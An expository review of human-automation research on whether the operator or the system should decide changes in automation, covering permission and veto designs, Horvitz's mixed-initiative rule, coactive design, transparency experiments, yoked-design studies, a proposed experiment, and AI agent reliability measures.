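A designer can split the decision about a change between the system and the operator. The system proposes a change and the operator approves it, so the operator does not have to notice that one is needed. The system can also explain its changes, which might make them easier to foresee even if the operator has no say in them. Both take some of the operator's attention, so they ease the trade-off only if they save more work than they create.

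### Permission, vetoes and silence

Asking permission and allowing a veto are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An operator who answers every message promptly would get the same changes either way. If nobody answers, a system that needs permission does nothing, while one that allows a veto makes the change.

A third design lets the system decide when a person doesn't answer in time. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. While navigating, the robot could ask a person whether the objects ahead were rocks, or whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

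| Design | What happens if the operator does not answer | Risk when the operator is overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Nothing changes | The operator goes without help they need |
| Veto | The change goes ahead | The operator gets a change they do not want or have not noticed |
| Question with a time limit | The system decides | The operator cannot tell which way it will decide |

Suppose a system proposes 100 changes, and the operator would want 70 of them but is so busy that they miss half the messages. If the system needs permission for each change, 35 of the wanted changes never happen, but no unwanted ones do. With a veto, all 70 wanted changes go ahead, along with 15 unwanted ones. The veto is better if unwanted changes do little harm, as with a rearranged display. Permission is better if one unwanted change could be disastrous. Requiring permission also means that an operator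 who misses a message is not surprised by a change.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Requests for permission also interrupt people who need no help. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed a rule for deciding when to ask. He was responding to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, and wanted to combine direct manipulation with software that acts on a user's behalf.

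Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for the email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used the message's text to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was higher, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help, in one version through a talking animated character. If it was higher still, LookOut prepared the appointment or calendar page and told the user before displaying it. The user could then correct the details.

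The rule is to choose the option with the best expected result, meaning the average over many similar cases. Suppose an action scores 10 points if the user wants it and −10 if not, and doing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, acting scores an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

Suppose also that asking always loses the system 3 points, and that the system then does what the user chooses. Asking has an expected score of 10*p* − 3, because the system earns the 10 points if the user says yes and loses nothing more if the user says no.

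| Probability that the user wants the action | Do nothing | Act | Ask, if a question costs 3 | Ask, if a question costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −6 | −1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If the penalty for asking a question is 3 points, asking is better than doing nothing when the probability is above 0.3 and better than acting when it is below 0.7, so the system should ask between those values. If the penalty is 5 points, both thresholds move to 0.5, where all three options score the same, and asking is never strictly the best choice.

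The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the system should be surer before acting. Failing to help is worse for someone in a hurry, so the system should act on weaker evidence. An overloaded operator may be both concentrating and in a hurry, in which case these two adjustments conflict.

In an emergency, wanted help might gain 30 points and a question might lose 8, while unwanted help still loses 10. Asking is then never the best choice, and the system should act whenever the probability that help is wanted exceeds 0.25. But if the unwanted action would lose 40 points, perhaps because it takes the controls away from a pilot who is managing well, the system should ask when that probability is between about 0.27 and 0.8. Heavy workload is therefore a reason to stop asking about minor help,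 but not about changes that could do serious harm.

The rule works only as well as the estimate of what the user wants. If the software estimates a probability of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.5, it will act and gain nothing on average, whereas asking would have gained 2 points on average, even after the 3-point deduction for asking. Such mistakes are easy to undo in email, because the user can close an unwanted calendar page. Estimates of a pilot's mental state are less certain, and mistakes based on them matter more.

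Users who know the rule still cannot predict what the software will do, because they cannot see the probability it calculates for each message. LookOut helped with this by letting users set the thresholds themselves, so they could decide in advance how readily it would interrupt. It also had a manual setting in which a red check mark appeared whenever LookOut would otherwise have acted. Pointing at the icon displayed a summary of the intended action.

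Horvitz also tried to make questions less disruptive. After studying how long several users read messages before they wanted help, the researchers made LookOut wait longer when a message was longer. If the user ignored a question, the character withdrew. If LookOut could not identify the day, it displayed the relevant week instead of guessing. These are sensible ways to reduce interruptions, but Horvitz did not measure whether LookOut saved users effort overall.

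### Sharing parts of a task

Horvitz's rule covers actions that either the user or the software could start. People and machines can also share the smaller steps within an action, as Fong's robot did when it drove by itself but asked a person to identify rocks. In an earlier paper from 2010, also called *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated too much on what a machine can do alone and how much authority it has. They wanted designers to also consider how well it can work with others that it depends on or that depend on it.

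Such dependence tends to create new work. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person needs a guide dog to find a safe path, but also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an operator who hands navigation to a drone has to direct and follow it.

Coactive design is a method for planning these relationships. It has three requirements, which apply to the people as well as to the machines:

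- observability, which means that others can see the relevant parts of what one is doing and what one knows about the task;
- predictability, which means that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own;
- directability, which means that others can influence what one does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

A delivery drone is observable if its operator can see that its battery is low, predictable if it always turns back at the same battery level, and directable if the operator can send it to a nearer landing site. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee the others. The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 displayed its mode to the crew, but the captain did not expect it to leave the airspeed uncontrolled.

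To apply the method, designers list the steps of a task and assess who can do each one and who could help. A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug, for example, could ask a person to confirm what it has found. In other cases help is useful but not necessary, as when a robot finds a shorter route than a person would have chosen.

Johnson and colleagues recommend only enough of each quality to support the relationships that the task requires, because too much information can cause as much trouble as too little. They therefore don't advise simply adding more displays, but they leave designers to work out how much is enough.

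A small trial suggests that shared work can involve a lot of communication. Johnson and colleagues had 12 people work in teams of two to eight to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each person could see only the room they were in. Typically, about 60 percent of their messages were progress reports and information about where blocks were. The task did not strictly require these messages, but people exchanged more of them when the order of the blocks was more complex.

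All the participants were human, so the trial cannot show how much effort it takes to coordinate with a machine. It does illustrate why Johnson and colleagues expect a "coordination penalty" whenever people hand tasks to robots. Sharing a task may make it less work to do, but the partners also have to keep each other informed.

### What an explanation needs to show

A common model of transparency, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), has three levels: what a system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. A drone might display that it is returning to base because its battery is low and the wind is against it, and that it expects to land in six minutes.

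These kinds of information help with different sorts of unpredictability. A reason displayed after a change helps the operator understand what happened and perhaps foresee the next change of the same kind. The operator needs a forecast to know about a change in advance. With either one, the operator can tell that the system's reasoning is wrong only by checking it against other information.

Explanations can add to an operator's workload or reduce it, depending on how often the operator reads them. Suppose an operator needs to understand one in four of a system's decisions and, without an explanation, has to check three indicators at four seconds each. That takes 12 seconds for each decision they check, or an average of three seconds across all decisions. If an explanation takes four seconds to read and the operator reads it every time, it adds a second per decision. If they read it only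 when they need it, the average falls to one second, but they have to recognise which decisions need explaining.

Experiments so far suggest that explanations more often help than hinder. For *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments, published by January 2021, that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. About half concerned military tasks, such as operating drones.

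Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, both when people responded to a system's proposals and when they supervised it. The results varied, however, with the task, the type of system and how far designers had built the explanations into people's main displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues compared the direction of the findings and did not calculate an average effect, so their review does not show how large the benefit is.

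*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large improvement in accuracy and a medium improvement in speed when automation was transparent. People also relied on it more, which is useful when the automation is right but may be harmful when it is wrong.

These benefits may come only from certain kinds of information. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency led people to use automated advice more accurately, make correct decisions faster and rate their workload lower. Telling them how confident the automation was did not make their use of it more accurate.

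These findings suggest that explanations sometimes save at least as much attention as they take. But in many of the experiments, people had to judge a system's proposals, and they would have needed its reasons for that anyway. An operator busy with other work may have less use for the same explanation.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Tatasciore and colleagues, who found that choosing a level of transparency did not make people more accurate, also examined how people treated wrong advice. In their two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 simulated missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 80 percent of the time.

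With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, along with bar graphs showing how it had calculated the scores. Each participant completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency, and 50 in which they could choose between the two levels.

When participants could choose, they chose high transparency on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. In the first experiment, they tended to request it for missions they had rated as harder. But 12 of the 73 participants in that experiment never requested it, and neither did 21 of the 88 in the second.

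In the first experiment, participants rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice than after those without one, even though there were half as many missions with a choice. The second experiment measured workload after every mission and found no reliable difference. These participants gained no accuracy from reading explanations only when necessary, and they may have had to work harder.

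In the first experiment, participants accepted the Recommender's correct advice 92 percent of the time with high transparency and 88 percent with low transparency. The Recommender was right on 80 of every 100 missions, so this amounts to about three more correct decisions per 100. With high transparency, participants were no better at rejecting the 20 wrong recommendations and were more inclined overall to agree with the Recommender.

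Pooling the two experiments with four earlier ones produced a similar pattern. High transparency improved overall accuracy, sped up correct decisions and lowered workload ratings. But accuracy improved because participants accepted good advice more often, not because they rejected bad advice more often.

The bar graphs did contain evidence of the Recommender's errors. If it had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. To notice this, participants had to compare the graph with the map, which meant repeating part of the work the Recommender was supposed to do for them. They also had to judge whether the error mattered, since some errors did not change which vehicle was better.

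A designer could instead draw attention to any difference between the map and the calculation. But software that could detect every such difference could also correct it, and people would still have to find any errors it missed.

### Suggestions and explanations for Army aviators

The Recommender only gave advice. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in a system that could take over tasks. They also compared a system that suggested each change with one that imposed it. The participants were 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 hours of flight experience.

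The aviators did four jobs at once in a desktop simulation. They responded to warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. A computer model estimated their workload from the combination of jobs under way, so the system did not need heart or eye measurements.

In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red when the estimated workload became too high, to suggest automating a particular job, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the forced sessions, the system took over the job without asking and the aviator could not take it back. Half of the sessions of each kind included a panel that displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds for changes, and let aviators adjust some of the system's decision-making. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with every combination.

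| Average result | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating on the NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Efficiency at doing several jobs at once | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the current situation, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what would happen next, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
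| Share of viewing time spent on the fuel job while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The results favour suggestions over forced changes. Aviators understood the situation better in the voluntary sessions. One of the questions was which jobs had been automated, and they were more likely to know this if they had operated the switches themselves. They also spent less time watching the automated fuel job, which fits Billings and Woods's warning that people have to keep watching a system that might step in at any moment. Responding to the suggestions did not noticeably increase their workload ratings.

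The effect of the panel is harder to interpret. On average, workload ratings hardly differed with and without it, and the aviators multitasked more efficiently with it. These averages do not support Vogl and colleagues, who conclude that the panel increased workload and made multitasking harder, and who recommend hiding such information by default during demanding work.

Vogl and colleagues may have the direction of this effect backwards in their written conclusions. For their statistical analysis, they reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would indicate more workload. The table above restores the original signs. They also conclude that anticipation was better without the panel, although the averages were much higher with it. Unless the published averages are wrong, the panel's clearest drawback was poorer understanding of the current situation, mainly when the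 system imposed its changes.

The anticipation scores come close to a direct measure of predictability, because the researchers paused the simulation and asked the aviators what would happen next. However, their example question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. An aviator could answer that correctly without knowing which job the system was about to take over.

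In the voluntary sessions, the aviators received suggestions and controlled the switches, while in the forced sessions they did neither. A comparison with aviators who controlled the switches but received no suggestions would show whether the suggestions themselves helped. The experiment also did not include a veto, so it cannot show whether aviators would have understood the situation as well if the system had acted unless they objected.

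## What happens when the user or the system is in charge

Users must put effort into deciding when to change an adaptable system, while an adaptive system makes that decision itself and can surprise them. Few experiments have compared the two directly. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) cites a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun that found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation.

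User control and system control are also hard to compare fairly. If the two versions of a system differ in how much help they give or how fast they run, those differences, rather than who decides, may explain the results.

### Menus that users or software rearrange

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested 27 students on three kinds of computer menu. Each menu had a top section that gave quick access to up to four items. In the static menu, the researchers filled this section with the four items the task would require most often. In the adaptive menu, software kept two recently used and two frequently used items there. In the adaptable menu, the section started empty and the students could fill it themselves by clicking arrows.

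With each menu, the students made the same 200 selections twice, in an order taken from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word. The researchers renamed the commands after things such as cities and drinks so that nobody could rely on knowing Word. The students could rearrange the adaptable menu only during the break between the two runs.

| Menu | Average time, first run | Average time, second run | Second run, 22 students who customised effectively | Students who preferred it |
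|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 seconds | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | 411 seconds | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | 354 seconds | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

In the second run, the static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one. The adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one, except among students who used the adaptable menu first. Four of the five students who did not customise it effectively had used it first, so they had not yet seen a well-arranged menu.

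These times exclude customising, which took 142 seconds on average. With that added to both runs, the adaptable menu took about 870 seconds and the adaptive menu about 690. This comparison is slightly unfair to the adaptable menu, because the adaptive one started with the four best items already in place.

Customising could still save time over a longer period. The students who customised effectively were about 26 seconds faster in the second run than with the adaptive menu. At that rate, they would need five or six runs to recover the 142 seconds. Since 200 selections represented about four weeks of the assistant's work, that would take about five months of ordinary use.

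The researchers knew in advance which items the students would need, so the static menu's good result doesn't mean that designers should prefer fixed menus. Students seemed to dislike the way the adaptive menu changed. Fifteen called it the most frustrating of the three menus, while only one said this of the adaptable menu, and six complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent. But the researchers did not test whether students could predict where an item would be.

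Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) studied unpredictability more directly in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They gave 23 people a version of Word with an extra toolbar showing copies of eight buttons. In the predictable version, these were the eight buttons the person had used most recently. In the unpredictable version, the buttons changed at random, although the researchers controlled how often the right one was there. Each version contained the button the person needed either 50 or 70 percent of the time.

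Higher accuracy cut the average time for a set of 60 buttons from 197 to 177 seconds. Predictability made no significant difference to the time, which averaged 188 seconds with the predictable toolbar and 186 with the random one. People felt more in control when the toolbar was predictable and when it was more accurate. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 4.4 with the predictable toolbar at 50 percent accuracy and 4.3 with the random toolbar at 70 percent.

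Gajos and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 16 of the participants. They looked at the toolbar first and failed to find their button there 41 percent of the time when the toolbar was random, and 34 percent when it was predictable. Some of them had apparently learned when the toolbar was worth checking, although the sample was too small to be sure.

Every button in this experiment also stayed in its usual place, so a user misled by the toolbar lost only the time it took to glance at it. Misjudging what an autopilot will do may have much worse consequences. The results suggest that people will put up with an unpredictable system if it is useful and its mistakes do little harm. No version let people control the toolbar themselves, so the results cannot show whether they would do better that way.

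### Steering that the driver or the car adjusts

In a car, the driver has to keep driving while the setting changes. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022) studied steering gain, which is how far the front wheels turn for a given movement of the steering wheel. High gain saves effort in sharp curves but makes it harder to hold a steady line on a straight road.

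Twenty-four drivers aged 22 to 30 drove a simulated car at a constant 100 kilometres per hour. The 14-kilometre road had a section with slower traffic to overtake, an empty straight and a series of curves. Each driver completed it four times: with low gain throughout, with high gain throughout, with the car switching between the two at three fixed places, and with the driver switching by button. When drivers had the button, the dashboard showed an arrow as advice to switch at the same three places.

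On the curves, drivers reported less effort and kept to their lane better when the car changed the setting than when they changed it themselves with a button. Melman and colleagues suggest that this was because drivers with the button had to decide when to press it, and some spent part of the time in the wrong setting. One drove all the curves with low gain. The results cannot show how much of the difference came from the effort of deciding and how much from poor decisions.

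However, the two versions did not differ significantly in effort ratings for the overtaking section or in overall workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

Drivers were divided on the automatic system. Twelve ranked it first of the four, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Nine ranked the button first, and only four ranked it third or fourth. When Melman and colleagues asked the drivers to choose between the two, 11 chose the automatic system and 13 chose the button.

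This experiment barely tested unpredictability, so the low rankings are weak evidence that drivers dislike it. The car always switched gain at the same kind of place, a practice drive had introduced drivers to the system, and the dashboard changed colour with the gain. Some drivers may instead have disliked high gain, which the automatic system imposed on them in curves. Consistent with this, drivers who ranked constant low gain higher also tended to choose low gain more often when they had the button.

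Drivers were most likely to be surprised in the overtaking section, where the car returned to low gain while they were still passing other vehicles. Melman and colleagues think this may explain why the automatic system did not reduce drivers' effort there. This is plausible, but they did not ask whether drivers had expected the change.

The arrows spared drivers some of the work of noticing that a change would help, so the button was not a pure test of adaptable automation either. Even so, about ten drivers switched to high gain before the arrow for the curves appeared. They could see the curves coming, which is easier than noticing that you are becoming overloaded.

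### A robot that works faster or slower

Berretta and colleagues compared the two approaches on a factory task. Participants assembled a gearbox four times with a robot arm that held parts, placed them and inserted screws. For ten participants, the robot always moved at 65 percent of its top speed. Eleven could choose between 30, 65 and 100 percent by pressing a button. For the remaining six, a camera measured how far their head and hands were from the robot. The robot moved at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed down as they approached and stopped at 25 centimetres.

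| Average result | Fixed speed | Participant chose the speed | Robot adjusted its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of one assembly cycle | 446 seconds | 381 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Autonomy in making decisions, from 1 to 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Task demands, from 1 (too low) to 7 (too high) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Flow, or absorption in the task, from 1 to 11 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

The differences in assembly time were all significant, but they could come largely from the speeds that Berretta and colleagues built into each version. The fixed-speed robot could never speed up. The robot with buttons started at 65 percent, and participants changed its speed only about once on average. The adaptive robot ran at full speed whenever the person was far enough away. The results therefore do not show that a robot makes better decisions about speed than a person does.

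The people who chose the speed had higher ratings for autonomy but also for demands. Both differences were significant only compared with the fixed-speed group. The two variable-speed groups did not differ significantly from each other in autonomy, demands or flow, but with six and eleven people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Higher demands were not necessarily a drawback here. The middle of the scale meant that the demands were exactly right, and all three groups gave ratings below it, though the people who controlled the robot came closest. Having to make decisions may be welcome on a dull task, but it could make things worse for an overloaded pilot.

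Berretta and colleagues also excluded four of their original 31 participants for failing a check on whether the robot's speed had been fixed, automatic or under their own control. Such exclusions are a common way to make sure an experiment worked as intended. But they remove people who misunderstood the system, and they matter if the question is how well people can predict it.

### Separating the decision from the change

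All these experiments varied other things besides who was in charge. To deal with this, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, gave some participants a "yoked" partner, who received the same changes in automation at the same times but had no control over them. The amount of automation therefore cannot explain any difference in the workload the two report.

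Each of the two experiments had 40 students, of whom 36 remained in the analysis. The students kept a moving circle on a target, balanced fuel between tanks and watched for failures in an automated system. They also memorized the readings on a set of gauges. Only the target task could switch between manual and automatic.

In the first experiment, an EEG index of the student's engagement triggered the switches. In the second, students could press the space bar to automate the target task for ten seconds. Half of the students in each experiment received the switches triggered by a partner.

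| Group | What decided the switches | Workload rating, out of 100 | Error on the fuel task | Gauge readings recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | The student's own EEG | 58.6 | 160 | 68% |
| Partners of that group | Another student's EEG | 63.3 | 146 | 61% |
| Adaptable | The student | 73.5 | 183 | 64% |
| Partners of that group | Another student | 60.5 | 128 | 71% |

Students who chose the changes themselves rated their workload significantly higher than their partners did, by 13 points, and made significantly more errors on the fuel task. The partners had no obvious way to foresee the changes. If this unpredictability made their work any harder, the effort of deciding must have added even more to the other students' workload.

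Pressing the key cannot have been much work. Most students used the automation about 7 percent of the time, which comes to about 19 presses over the 45-minute experiment, or one every two to three minutes. Bailey and colleagues argue that the students' main burden was monitoring their own performance and judging whether they needed help.

The design probably made the adaptable system look worse than it had to. Each press gave only ten seconds of help, so a student who wanted two minutes had to press 12 times. Bailey and colleagues took the ten seconds from the average length of the automatic periods in the first experiment, and they acknowledge that a longer period, or one that students chose, might have worked better. An operator who could hand over the task until further notice would have fewer decisions to make.

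The surprises were also mild. An unexpected switch relieved a partner of one task for ten seconds, and the partner then resumed it. The partners did not have to correct the automation on that task or explain its actions to anyone.

The brain-based group rated its workload about 15 points lower than the students who decided for themselves, and this difference was also significant. But the EEG may not be the reason. The brain-based group did not differ significantly in workload, or in performance on the three main tasks, from its own partners, who received help at moments timed to suit another person's brain. The simplest explanation is that neither the brain-based group nor its partners had to decide when to get help.

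Among students inclined to trust automation, those whose own EEG controlled the switches remembered more gauge readings than those who received someone else's switches, which was the one sign that the timing mattered. The published version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), also reports better awareness of the gauges with the brain-based system than with the adaptable one, but in the manuscript's direct comparison, only workload differed significantly. Both versions measured whether students could recall what the gauges had displayed, not whether they could predict the next switch.

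### Good and bad triggers

The results are less favourable to adaptive automation when its triggers are poor. In 2012, Sauer and colleagues compared three versions of a simulated process-control system, with 36 participants working in both noisy and quiet conditions. In one version, participants set the level of automation themselves. In the second, the level changed in response to particular events, and in the third, it changed in response to the participant's performance.

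None of the versions led to clearly better performance. People rated their workload, fatigue and anxiety higher when their performance triggered changes in the automation than in either of the other versions. Those who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and were more confident. The two adaptive versions differed in workload, so "the system decides" is too broad to treat as a single condition.

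The difference has at least two possible explanations. Melman and colleagues mention that the performance trigger may have been too insensitive, so the system seldom helped. In that case, it was not adaptive enough. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, suggests that people may experience such a trigger as a correction. An operator who loses a task after a small mistake, and thinks they could have recovered, may worry about the next one. If this explains the difference, the system added to the strain even when it worked as intended.

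Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies also found that performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Triggers that responded to the operator's state did best, and those that responded to events came in between. The meta-analysis does not show whether the user or the system should decide, because it counted both kinds of system as adaptive and compared them with static automation or manual control.

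Melman and colleagues describe another experiment in which people reported more workload when the machine changed the level of automation than when they changed it themselves. They found the machine's criteria for these changes confusing or inappropriate. When they were in charge, many chose the highest level, which left them with little to do. However, a system that stays at one level adapts less.

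A comparison of drone interfaces produced a more even result. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise what appears to be the experiment that Kidwell and colleagues published in 2012. Participants supervised several simulated drones and analysed images, with varying amounts of help from automation. In some trials, the amount of help changed with their performance. In others, they could change it themselves at any time.

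Participants took slightly longer over the images when they were in charge of the automation, but did slightly better on a separate task that required them to notice changes. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that managing the automation takes time but may also keep people alert to the unexpected. That would make some of the extra effort worthwhile, especially in a job where the operator has to catch rare problems. However, the differences were small, and the task tested whether participants noticed changes that had already happened, not whether they could predict them.

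### Differences between people

The same system can suit some people and annoy others, and an average can hide this. In *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002) had 18 people use a conference website that recommended events. One version updated the recommendations automatically, and the other did so only on request. Reactions to the two versions differed greatly from person to person. Jameson and Schwarzkopf attribute this partly to stable individual differences and partly to unpredictable features of the situation.

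Among the drone participants, highly extraverted people tended to choose a level of automation that acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people preferred one that needed their consent before acting. The correlation was very strong, but it does not show which group chose more wisely.

Preference is also a poor guide to performance. In the menu experiment, 16 of the 27 students thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, although it was no faster on average than the static one, even in the second run. Feeling in control seems to make people think they are working well. This feeling may still matter to a designer, because people can refuse to use a system they dislike. But a high rating for user control is weak evidence that the control was worth the effort.

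### Which results fit the trade-off

The experiments differ in what they held constant, and most of them did not measure how well people could predict the system.

| Experiment | Were the changes the same in both versions? | What triggered the system's changes | Measure of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findlater and McGrenere | No | Recent and frequent use | None |
| Gajos and colleagues | There was no user-controlled version | Recent use, or chance | Ratings and eye movements |
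| Melman and colleagues | Nearly, because drivers received matching advice | Fixed places on the road | None |
| Berretta and colleagues | No, and the robot's speeds differed | Distance from the person | None |
| Bailey and colleagues | Yes, within each yoked pair | Brain activity | None |
| Ruff and Calhoun | No | Performance on several tasks | None reported |

The evidence that control takes effort is fairly good. The yoked pairs are the strongest evidence, because the students in control had the same automation as their partners and still found the work harder. The drivers' effort on curves and the time that students spent customising their menus also support this. Sauer and colleagues' results do not, since people who controlled the automation reported no more workload than those whose automation responded to events. The system's triggers may have caused extra work, but that explanation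 came after the results.

The size of the effect may depend on whether people have to notice without prompts that they need a change. The students who pressed the space bar had no prompts, and their workload rose by 13 points. Arrows prompted Melman and colleagues' drivers, and red switches prompted the Army aviators in Vogl and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, overall workload was about the same whether the user or the system made the changes. One possible explanation is that noticing the need for help takes more effort than pressing the button, but the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion.

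There is much less evidence about the harm caused by surprises. Frustration with the adaptive menu and low rankings for the automatic steering are indirect signs of it, but both have other possible explanations. In the one experiment that varied predictability by itself, making the system unpredictable did not slow people down, but a mistake took only a glance to deal with. Researchers have mostly measured the effort of control, in settings where surprises did little harm, so their results do not show that this effort is a greater burden than the surprise of losing control.

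### An experiment that could decide

A better test would add another group to the yoked design of Bailey and colleagues' second experiment. Unlike the deciders, the partners in that experiment did not have to decide and did not know when a change was coming. The new group would receive the same changes with a short warning, such as a countdown. Comparing this group with the deciders would isolate the effort of deciding, and comparing it with the unwarned partners would isolate the effect of surprise.

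| Group | Has to notice the need for a change | Has to make the decision | Knows when the change will come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompted deciders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warned partners | No | No | Yes |
| Unwarned partners | No | No | No |

Suppose the deciders rated their workload at 70, the warned partners at 58 and the unwarned partners at 64. Deciding would then add 12 points to workload, and surprise would add 6. Without the warned group, researchers would see only the 6-point gap between deciders and unwarned partners, and would underestimate both effects. Reading the countdown would also take some effort, so they would have to keep it simple.

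The task should make everyone busy at the same moments. Otherwise a change that suits the decider may come at a bad time for the partner, and the effect of bad timing would be mistaken for the effect of surprise. A fifth group should use an adaptive system whose trigger has already proved reliable on the same task. Without this group, the experiment would compare human decisions only with changes that another human had chosen.

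That system would need yoked partners of its own, because any change may help people by breaking up the work. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this by comparing changes based on the operator's performance with changes made on a timer. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, the timer group had fewer changes, so the comparison was not exact, and Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked design for the next study.

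To measure how well people predict the automation's behavior, the researchers could pause the task, as Vogl and colleagues did, and ask whether the automation will change in the next 30 seconds and, if so, what it will do. They would need to score separately how many of the real changes people foresee and how often people expect a change that does not come. Overall accuracy could mislead, because if a change follows only one pause in ten, someone who always answers "no" will be right 90 percent of the time without foreseeing any change.

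Workload needs at least two measures, such as ratings and a secondary task, because they can give different results. Adaptiveness is easier to measure in a scripted task, as the share of time the automation is in the setting that suits the situation. This share would show whether operators were saving effort by leaving the system alone.

The experiment should also vary how much harm a surprise can do. In some sessions, an unexpected change might only rearrange the display. In others, it might hand back a task that goes wrong within seconds if nobody attends to it, much as the Asiana crew had to control the airspeed but did not realise it. If surprise harms performance much more in those sessions, the mild surprises in the existing experiments are a poor guide to its effects in cockpits.

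A new experiment would need more people than most of the existing ones had. If ratings varied as much as in Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, about 20 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13-point difference between two groups. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 75 per group. The participants should also return over several days, since practice could make the decisions quicker and the system easier to predict.

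The prompted deciders' results would be especially informative. If they predicted the changes as well as the deciders did, reported no more workload than the warned partners and kept the automation equally well suited to the situation, then a simple prompt would have removed most of the effort of control without making the changes harder to predict. If their workload stayed close to the deciders', the effort would come from making the decision itself, and better prompts would do little to reduce it.

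## Does a more capable system loosen the trade-off?

The experiments on who should control automation mostly compared systems of similar ability. A more capable system might ease the trade-off, because operators have less need to predict or check what a system will do if it rarely makes mistakes. But a more capable system can also act in more ways, and people may give it longer and harder jobs, so operators have more to predict.

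Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a system makes a mistake in one of every 100 actions and a typical job takes 50 actions, so it averages one mistake every two jobs. An improved version makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 actions. If users kept giving it 50-action jobs, it would average one mistake every 20 jobs. But if they now give it 500-action jobs, it still averages one mistake every two jobs, and anyone looking for the mistake has ten times as many actions to search.

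### Ability and consistency in AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Tests suggest that their capability has improved faster than their consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding information online and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing bookings. They tried each task five times under the same conditions. Newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks.

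One of the reliability measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. If it succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, its score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

Inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict an agent. If an agent has a 60 percent chance of success each time it receives a particular request, a person who knows only the request can predict the outcome correctly at most 60 percent of the time, by always expecting success, no matter how much experience they have with the agent.

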